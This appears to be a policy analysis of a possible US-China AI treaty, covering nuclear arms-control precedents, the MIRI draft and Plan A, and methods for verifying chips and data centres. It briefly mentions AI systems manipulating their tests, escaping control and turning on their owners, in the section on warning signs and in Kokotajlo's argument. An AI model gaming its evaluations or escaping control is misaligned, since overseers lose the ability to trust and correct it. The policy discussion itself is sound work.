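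The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty put the United States at only a small disadvantage to Russia, because it had never covered missiles on ships and aircraft. The disadvantage was greater in Asia, where China was not a party and built freely. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, and that about 95% of them would have violated the treaty if China had joined. The United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after leaving the treaty, but did not send a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines until April 2024. China had not broken any commitment under the treaty, so better detection of violations would not have helped. A US-China pact on AI would bind both countries, but a third country could stay outside it and build freely, as China did.

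### START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and Russia to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads each, and both had met the limit by 2001. New START, in force from 2011, lowered it to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could hold a large reserve of launchers and quickly put them into service.

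The two governments told each other where their missiles and bombers were, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors chose a missile, the host opened the missile's nose but left soft covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, since the inspections revealed little beyond the number of warheads, which the treaty limited.

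New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he demanded that Washington end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. He later said Russia would stay within the main limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

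American intelligence agencies then had to judge Russia's compliance from a distance. The State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had made no large increase above the limits, but said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, notes that three annual reports in a row could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Without inspections, the United States could still have noticed a large buildup, but it couldn't settle a dispute over a few dozen warheads.

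The United States also had a large reserve to draw on. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's end, estimates how quickly it could deploy more warheads:

| American force | Warheads it could realistically add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Several years for the part that needs silos refilled |

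Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. Each side could therefore respond to the other's cheating with weapons it already had. An AI developer that has paused would need something similar, such as idle chips and a team ready to restart.

In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no such agreement, according to the US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. By August, Moscow saw no point in making further proposals,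 according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

China was part of the reason. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in February that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to RFE/RL's report on the treaty's expiry. China refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks for now because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

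Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the two sides could accept inspections, but not why New START ended. Russia stopped cooperating because of the conflict over Ukraine, and the United States had lost interest in limits that did not bind China. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues more broadly that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to keep the present international order while Russia and China want to overturn it. Putin's demands over Ukraine support this argument. But Russia seems to have stayed at or near the limits for three years after it shut the inspectors out, so a government that opposes American aims may still find a limit useful.

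### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The United States maintained that it had never stolen secrets for its companies, so only China would have to change its behavior. In 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and shortly before Xi's visit it was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

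Neither side could inspect the other's hackers, but American companies could look for intruders in their own networks. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government made their first new intrusion attempt one day after the promise. FireEye, another security company, found that the number of successful intrusions under way by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

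FireEye's figures also show that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The criminal charges may have contributed, and so may Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and campaign against corruption, which made it harder for officers to hack for private profit. The figures may overstate the fall. China's civilian intelligence service took over work from the army, and its hackers were harder to detect. They also broke into companies that manage other firms' computer networks, so a single intrusion could reach many victims.

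By late 2018, American officials were openly saying that China had broken the promise. That December, the Justice Department charged two hackers it accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. The charges came three years after the promise, and its wording made violations difficult to prove. It allowed stealing aircraft designs to help an air force but not to help a Chinese manufacturer, and the same designs could be used for either purpose.

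The evidence for a temporary fall in intrusions is stronger than the evidence for a lasting end to commercial theft. The United States lost an unknown quantity of trade secrets and put off sanctions that might have had more effect in 2015 than later. Neither government offered to open its intelligence agencies to inspection, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. If the promise did reduce theft for a while, the threat of sanctions was probably a bigger reason than the chance of detection. American companies could at least find traces of a break-in on their own computers, whereas a secret AI training run in China would leave no such traces in the United States.

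### How AI differs from these weapons

Governments built or ordered the warships and missiles in these agreements, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. The small number of such companies makes this less of an obstacle. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in the two countries, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade controls had to reach. Nuclear inspectors also already work in privately owned power plants. But the number of organisations that matter grows once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify.

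Civilian uses are a harder problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain a rival's military technology without giving up the technology's benefits to the civilian economy. A battleship has no civilian use, but the same data centre can train a dangerous model, run a hospital's software or forecast the weather. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large and distinctive. AI partly resembles both, because a big data centre is as hard to hide as a shipyard, but its computations are as hard to see from outside as what a Soviet drug plant was making.

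Software can also be copied. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy missiles in front of each other's inspectors and know that replacing them would take years. If a company deleted a model, nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy. Limiting future training is therefore easier than taking back an ability that a country already has. Admitting inspectors is also riskier for AI than for missiles, because a spy on the inspection team could steal the model itself, not just information about it.

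AI also changes much faster. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection exposed no other secrets, two states could always make an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would reveal cheating at once, and the other side could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. Such a fast response is doubtful for AI, because a developer that had paused might have sold its chips or lost its researchers and would need time to restart. In Gan's model the complying side has only months to respond, whereas the United States took about five years to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty and three years to bring charges over the promise on hacking.

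### What carries over from nuclear verification

Baker studied half a century of nuclear inspections for lessons on how to verify limits on AI. The study covers only limits on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main problems would be no worse than the ones nuclear inspectors have already managed.

The best evidence comes from declared sites, where Baker found no case in which a state had diverted enough material for a bomb while under the IAEA's full safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret sites, which the original safeguards missed. Negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find such sites, and thought that wider search powers would be unacceptable. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had come close to a bomb, governments wrote a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit almost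 any location. The IAEA still depends on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated undeclared sites in four countries, and in three of them it began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies.

Many of the methods would work for chips. States could declare where their chips are, and inspectors could check the serial numbers of a random sample, watch the gates of chip factories and visit suspicious buildings at short notice. Baker thinks the direct cost would be bearable. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and had about $150 million for verification in 2022. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centres worldwide at 100 to 1,000, but companies have built many more since, so the comparison is now less favourable. Far fewer places can make advanced chips than can produce or process uranium, which would be a clear advantage for AI inspectors.

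Other nuclear inspection methods have no equivalent for AI. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade scatter tiny particles that an inspector can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, but a forbidden training run leaves no such particles. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a computer was doing from a limited look at its code, chips or the finished model. Baker is unsure how much secret information AI inspectors would need to see. If they needed a great deal, Coe and Vaynman's problem would return in a severe form.

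Baker's conclusion therefore holds only if engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them, and governments set up a modest inspection system early, with powers they can expand later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew this way. The IAEA began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow relied on satellites for 15 years before they allowed inspectors into each other's missile bases. If AI inspections developed at the same pace, they would arrive too late for the dangers that Amodei and others expect.

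The good record of START and New START is also weaker evidence than it looks. Baker acknowledges that there is no sign either side ever tried to build a large secret force above the limits, so the treaties' inspectors never faced the kind of violation that would matter most in an AI pact.

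## What would a binding pact limit, and could the leader and the follower both accept it?

The nuclear treaties limited things inspectors could count, such as missiles and warheads. Proposals for a US-China pact on AI would limit training runs, chips, research or the capability of new models. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published in November 2025. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and brakes. The Center for American Progress proposes steps that could come before any limit.

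| Proposal | What it would limit | For how long | Who would be ahead meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, clusters of AI chips, and research into better methods | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | The US, with the models it already has |
| Plan A | The capability of new models, under a ceiling that both countries raise together | 2029 to 2040, with a full pause from 2035 | The US at first, then neither by much |
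| Warning signs and brakes | Particular steps in development, once an agreed sign of danger appears | Until safeguards catch up | Depends on whether the brake stops one country or both |
| Five first steps | Nothing yet | No limit to expire | The US, as now |

### The MIRI draft

MIRI fears that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction, so its draft would stop progress towards it altogether. The rules for a training run depend on its size:

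| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

The ban would cover models much smaller than today's best. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. MIRI set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the pact's officials could permit training runs above the limit for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

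For a training run in the middle range, a company could use only methods from an approved list. Before the run, it would have to submit its code and let officials see its data. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors from either country could therefore veto a project by a company from the other.

The MIRI draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared site, open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, which makes a banned run on a small undeclared cluster impractical. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above that limit, gather them into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips. Companies would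 still own their chips. Officials would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the two governments could cap yearly production to prevent either from stockpiling chips for a breakout.

Better training methods would gradually make a limit on compute alone ineffective. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. After four years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to research MIRI cites, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

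The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the checks. MIRI acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It thinks the ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. But a research ban would be much harder to define than a ban on training runs above a certain number of FLOP, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a general-purpose one.

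The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states through an Executive Council, of which they would at first be the only members. The council could act only if both agreed, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that manages the pact from day to day. Either country could therefore block a change that the pact needed. If better training methods made the limit of 10^24 FLOP too high, the head of the technical body could lower it at once, but the lower limit would expire after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

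MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore wouldn't have to prove what the violator intended.

MIRI concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead. American companies wouldn't fall behind on the first day, because they could still run the best existing models, but they could no longer use their larger stock of chips to build better models. China would also get chips more easily, since members would normally approve sales to each other, and this would leave little room for the present American export controls. However, both governments would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking machines, so Washington could continue to withhold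 those.

### Plan A

Plan A is a scenario, not a treaty text. It describes what might happen if the American government made wise decisions between now and 2040 while other countries pursued their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, in *AI 2040*, its announcement of the plan. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

In the AI 2040 Plan A scenario, as Gan summarises it, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with each country declaring its compute and the whole world halting new training runs for a time. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the next stage in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, companies such as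 OpenAI and Alibaba resume training in data centres that both countries audit. Their models have to stay under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. After the ceiling stops rising, expert-level AI works on how to make superintelligence safe. If that work fails, the pause can continue past 2040.

The AI Futures Project decided against a permanent halt because it expects any pact to break down eventually, and because secret projects get further the longer a halt lasts. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

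Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that companies would have to publish how they train their models. This would help safety researchers and let other companies and countries catch up, so Plan A would deliberately end the American lead. Kokotajlo wants others to catch up because that would stop a few people from controlling the most powerful AI.

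Publishing research is nearly the opposite of what MIRI proposes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research might lead someone to a method so efficient that it needs no giant data centre. A member of the project replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to a stricter version if governments supported it. Secrecy also has a weakness in a pact between two rivals, because if only the two governments knew of such a method, either could use it without the other's knowledge.

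Kokotajlo wants data centres built after the deal to be disabled or destroyed if it collapses, so that their accumulated compute can't fuel a new race. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its rival's territory. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that these sites would be valuable hostages, and that a false alarm might lead one side to strike the other's data centres before it lost its own.

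A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) finds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes over what to ban, other than the two presidents arguing it out or the countries destroying each other's chips. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a model that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The presidents shout at and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to American companies. Kokotajlo replied that the project had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose deal would be better than none. The MIRI draft handles this case better because a method that isn't on the approved list stays off it while the two governments argue, so a disagreement doesn't leave a dangerous project running.

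The project's own estimate, given in the interview, is a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

### Brakes and first steps

Wagman suggests that the US and China could agree on early warning signs rather than a permanent speed limit on AI development, which Wagman thinks is unrealistic to negotiate. The two countries disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI, but neither benefits if an AI system escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon. Wagman's suggested signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or stop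 before a model had that ability.

This approach doesn't require anyone to stop until a warning sign appears, which makes it easier to sign than a fixed ceiling. The leader would probably reach each sign first, though. If the pause applied only to the country whose model triggered it, American companies would have to wait while Chinese ones caught up. If it applied to both countries, China would have to stop because of an American model, perhaps on evidence that only Americans could examine. A company might also avoid looking closely for a sign that would force it to stop.

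The Center for American Progress would start with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", which the two sides could widen over time. Its working group on pacing would bring together officials, scientists, companies and safety groups. American officials would open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese side. The think tank also wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer. A country that complied alone with this part of a pact might therefore lose very little.

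### Who would accept second place?

The United States currently leads China, so the same limit would affect them differently depending on how high it is. If the limit is below both countries' best models, as in the MIRI draft, neither can build anything better and the gap stays roughly the same. If it matches the best American model, American companies have to stop while Chinese companies keep improving until they catch up, which takes about a year in Gan's main example. If it is above both countries' best models, the United States would reach it first and China later.

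Any equal ceiling would require the United States to give up the chance to extend its lead and China to give up the chance to overtake it. A low ceiling would also prevent China from catching up. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose to "trade throttling for pacing," which means the United States should be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI development and use that threat to get a deal that slows both countries.

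Plan A offers China something closer to a tie. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project thinks China would accept because it shares American fears about the speed of AI and is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Beijing sees itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, but China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. Chinese leaders might doubt that an eight-month lead would decide anything, and they would then have little reason to accept such an intrusive pact.

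Kokotajlo replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would need the deal less and the United States would need it more. This answers the objection that nobody would want Plan A, but the two countries may never want it at the same time. Both would be willing if neither was confident of winning, or if each feared its own AI more than the other country's.

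Kokotajlo relies on that fear to persuade the leader. Superintelligence might turn on the country that owns it or enable a president to become a dictator at home, both of which were very unlikely with nuclear weapons. Americans would therefore have reason to want limits even if they were sure of beating China. This argument works only on a government that believes the danger is close, and in September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

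### Fixed ratios

The two countries could also agree on unequal limits. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the American advantage in total AI compute at roughly 10 to 1, probably between 9 and 12 to 1. It suggests that Washington set its chip exports to keep the ratio at around 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1. Both proposals are for American export policy, but a pact could also base its limits on a ratio.

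Suppose the United States has computing power equal to 10 million H100s and China has 1 million. If a pact set the ratio at 8 to 1, China could add 250,000, for a total of 1.25 million. Both countries could then keep building as long as they grew at the same rate, but if each doubled its stock, the difference between them would also double.

A fixed ratio would require the United States to give up the chance to pull further ahead and China to accept a permanent deficit. A ratio of 8 to 1 would give China 12.5% of the American total, and Japan refused to keep accepting 60% under the Washington Naval Treaty.

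Someone would also have to measure the ratio. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make 200,000 of them, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. That gap of about 600,000 chips is more than twice the 250,000 at stake in the example, so negotiators could not rely on outside estimates.

### Chips in return for restraint

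Washington could offer China chips in exchange for restraint. It already allows some chip sales, but in exchange for money. In December 2025 the Trump administration reversed a policy of normally refusing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Under the terms listed by Esposito and Sergi (2026) in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Chinese customers can buy up to half as many as American customers do, a third party tests the chips in the United States before export, and the US Treasury collects a 25% tariff.

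These limits are loose compared with a ratio of 8 to 1. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100. If American customers in the earlier example bought 4 million chips, Chinese customers could buy 2 million, and the American advantage would fall from 10 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million.

In a trade of chips for restraint, the United States would give up part of its compute advantage, and China would accept limits on how it used the chips. This would favour China, because the chips would work for years, while China could end its restraint the day after they arrived. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in small batches or by sending them only to sites it can inspect.

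Neither government is certain to keep its part of a pact. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would give Congress 30 days to block any export licence for advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary. If it became law, Trump might promise chips that Congress then blocked. Esposito and Sergi also report that Beijing has indicated it will approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances, because it wants to build its own chip industry and distrusts Nvidia's ability to track the hardware. China may therefore not give up much to get more chips.

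### Shared benefits and a joint laboratory

A follower might accept limits more readily if it didn't have to win to benefit. Under Plan A, people everywhere could use the models that companies trained below the ceiling. American companies would give up their exclusive hold on the best AI, while Chinese companies would have to publish their methods and admit American auditors.

Equal access to models wouldn't keep the two countries equal for long. Alexander supposes that AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one, enough for the United States to crush China. Plan A therefore also caps each country's economic growth at one doubling a year. That would be far more intrusive than a cap on training and would require inspectors in factories as well as data centres.

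In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) rule out AI disarmament because a country that gave up frontier AI would also lose the medicines and wealth it might bring, whereas scrapping missiles frees money for things like hospitals. AI models are easier to share than missiles because copying them costs almost nothing. But a promise to share would not be enough, because a country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. They therefore propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that both governments fund well enough to make it the best in the world. Each country would adapt the laboratory's model to its own laws and values.

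The two countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, because a country with far less compute could run far fewer copies of the same model. An equal split of the 11 million chips in the earlier example would give each country 5.5 million, so the United States would have to let China use 4.5 million of its chips. That is probably more than any president could offer. China would give up an independent frontier programme and depend on a laboratory that the United States could leave.

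A joint laboratory would remove the fear of falling behind only while it stayed ahead of every secret project. Its Chinese and American researchers would know everything it had discovered, so either government could recall some of them to secretly improve on the shared model at home, starting from the frontier rather than several months behind it. The laboratory would therefore need the same inspections as a cap.

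### Small reciprocal steps

The two countries could also start with steps so small that neither would lose much if the other cheated. MIRI considers a version of its chip rules that begins with the largest sites. Each country would declare data centres of more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and those of more than 10,000 within the next 30. Foreign intelligence services probably know about most of these sites already, so declaring them would reveal little. Each side could check the other's list against its own information before going further. But a slow start would give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

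Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much Chinese progress builds on American work, so this would slow China too, though China could still catch up. A president could limit how far China caught up by setting an end date for the rules and renewing them only if China adopted similar ones.

Small steps would require the United States to give up some secrecy and perhaps a few weeks of its lead, and China to give up some secrecy about its data centres. Both could probably accept this. But the steps wouldn't settle who is ahead, so the dispute over the two countries' relative positions would return as soon as the steps began to limit capability.

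### States outside the pact

A pact that limited only the US and China would hold back superintelligence only until a third country could build it. MIRI estimates that the next closest country would get there "likely in a couple of years" after a US-China halt, although it is unsure how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. Its draft agreement would open the coalition to every state and put pressure on outsiders to join. Members could keep and run AI chips under supervision. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could also refuse to rent them computing power. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to stop it.

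The United States and China would need the cooperation of several other countries from the start. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them. Taiwan's participation is especially difficult to arrange because Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would object to its signing as a state. MIRI proposes copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

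In Plan A, other countries follow the rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes them as observers with something less than a real vote. Friedman objects that the plan assumes they will join easily, and that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put data centres rather than governments with their own interests. Giving them votes would create a different problem. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the author expected China to reject any body in which a majority of democracies could outvote it.

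### What the two governments have said

Trump has publicly refused to give up the American lead. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump described such efforts as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). After Xi's visit later that month, Trump told reporters why he refused to slow down, in remarks published by CBS News: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He also ruled out closer cooperation on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This would exclude both a joint laboratory and Plan A's open research.

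In November he spoke in friendlier terms of "joint guardrails", but he didn't withdraw his earlier remarks. Guardrails against the misuse of AI would be compatible with those remarks, but a ceiling that let China catch up would not.

Beijing also rejected Amodei's proposal, for different reasons. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". They were reacting to an essay that asked for a slowdown but also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

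Beijing therefore rejected a slowdown that came with a plan to keep China behind, so its refusal doesn't tell us how it would answer an offer of equal limits. The Center for American Progress notes that the post by Chinese state television before the September talks mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That is some evidence that China would discuss limits on particular dangers, but China has not said that it would slow frontier AI in general.

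### Are export controls leverage or an obstacle?

The American chip rule of 16 November restricts Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* (2026), it also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

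Supporters of such controls share McGuire's view that a wider American lead would give China a reason to accept limits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the Noahpinion blog, recommends extending the American lead to gain leverage over China and time to manage risks. Goldstein and Salib's threat of throttling depends on the same reasoning. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for months for a tougher line on chips, and that the rule strengthened his position before the Shenzhen talks.

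The controls affect something China needs. Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, and AI Frontiers expects the gap to grow because Huawei forecasts slower improvement than Nvidia's. Chinese companies' large orders for H200s and the scale of smuggling also suggest that domestic chips don't yet meet their needs.

The opposing case is that the controls deepen Beijing's suspicion that safety is a pretext. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that some countries use talk of national security to deny others advanced technology. The Insider, a Russian news site citing the Washington Post, reports that Chen linked the call for a slowdown directly to American controls on chips and AI software. Chen's argument has gained some support since then, because Amodei asked Washington to slow AI down and to restrict China's access to foreign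 data centres, and by November Washington had only restricted the access.

Controls also provoke retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing has leverage because American industry needs its gallium, germanium and antimony. It had suspended a ban on exporting these minerals to the United States only until late November. The broader trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

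Smuggling creates a more practical problem for a pact. The export controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to conceal hundreds of thousands of chips, which inspectors would later have to find. A company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting to obtaining them in breach of American law. Washington would probably have to promise not to punish such companies if it wanted an accurate register.

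Export controls give the United States leverage only if China can get them lifted by agreeing to something. The United States has not made that offer. Amodei wanted to keep the controls during a slowdown, and GZERO Media attributes the November rule largely to public anger over a spying scandal at Nvidia. Washington has also been willing to sell H200s for a 25% tariff, so China can get some relief without accepting any limit on AI. A serious offer would name the controls the United States would lift and the limits China would have to accept in return. It would also provide for restoring the controls if inspectors found a violation. Congress would have to support the offer, but GZERO Media expects lawmakers to add more export controls to the annual defence bill, which could come to a vote this month.

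## How could each side check the chips and data centres the other declares?

Each side would need to inspect the other's data centres to enforce any of these limits, because neither government would take the other's word for how its chips are used. Suppose China declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s, which would cost $600 million at $30,000 each. Running together, those chips could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty in about 35 hours, so American inspectors would have to confirm that nobody uses them for a banned training run. Chinese inspectors would do the same at American sites.

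The inspectors would have to establish that the declared chips are all there, that the operator has described their work truthfully, that the work is allowed, and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a violator needs only one gap, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest check. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job without the others:

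1. security features built into the chips
2. taps on the network that connects the chips
3. sensors that measure signals such as electric current from outside
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. spying by national intelligence agencies

The layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A job on a few dozen chips could fall within the margin of error of several layers and go undetected.

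### Counting the chips

The operator first enters every chip in a shared register, with its serial number, owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates the feasibility of such a register as high and estimates that it would take less than a year. A "high" rating means engineers already know how to do something, while "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The time estimates cover both design and deployment, and they assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates.

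Inspectors then visit and read the serial numbers of a random sample. If 200 of the 20,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 were missing, inspectors would have to look for about 3,000 chips to have the same chance. They might need the larger sample under MIRI's draft, because 20 H100s are enough to break its rule on undeclared clusters.

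An operator could also copy a serial number onto a worthless chip. A secret key stored inside each chip, or a fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing differences, would be harder to fake. MIRI's survey rates such identifiers as highly feasible within one to three years. Many AI chips already have some version of them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand tampering by a government with physical possession of the chips.

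Inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers them deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes site visits as established but invasive. It rates remote video inspection as slightly less established, and invasive only during setup. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

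Between visits, seals and cameras would guard against the removal of chips. A seal shows that someone has opened a server, though it can't stop them. Data centres already have security cameras, so the main change would be to let foreign inspectors install their own and point them at the chips. Both sides would also watch what passed through the gates, as American and Soviet monitors did at missile plants. MIRI's survey estimates that joint monitoring of the gates would take less than two years. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms and unmetered power cables.

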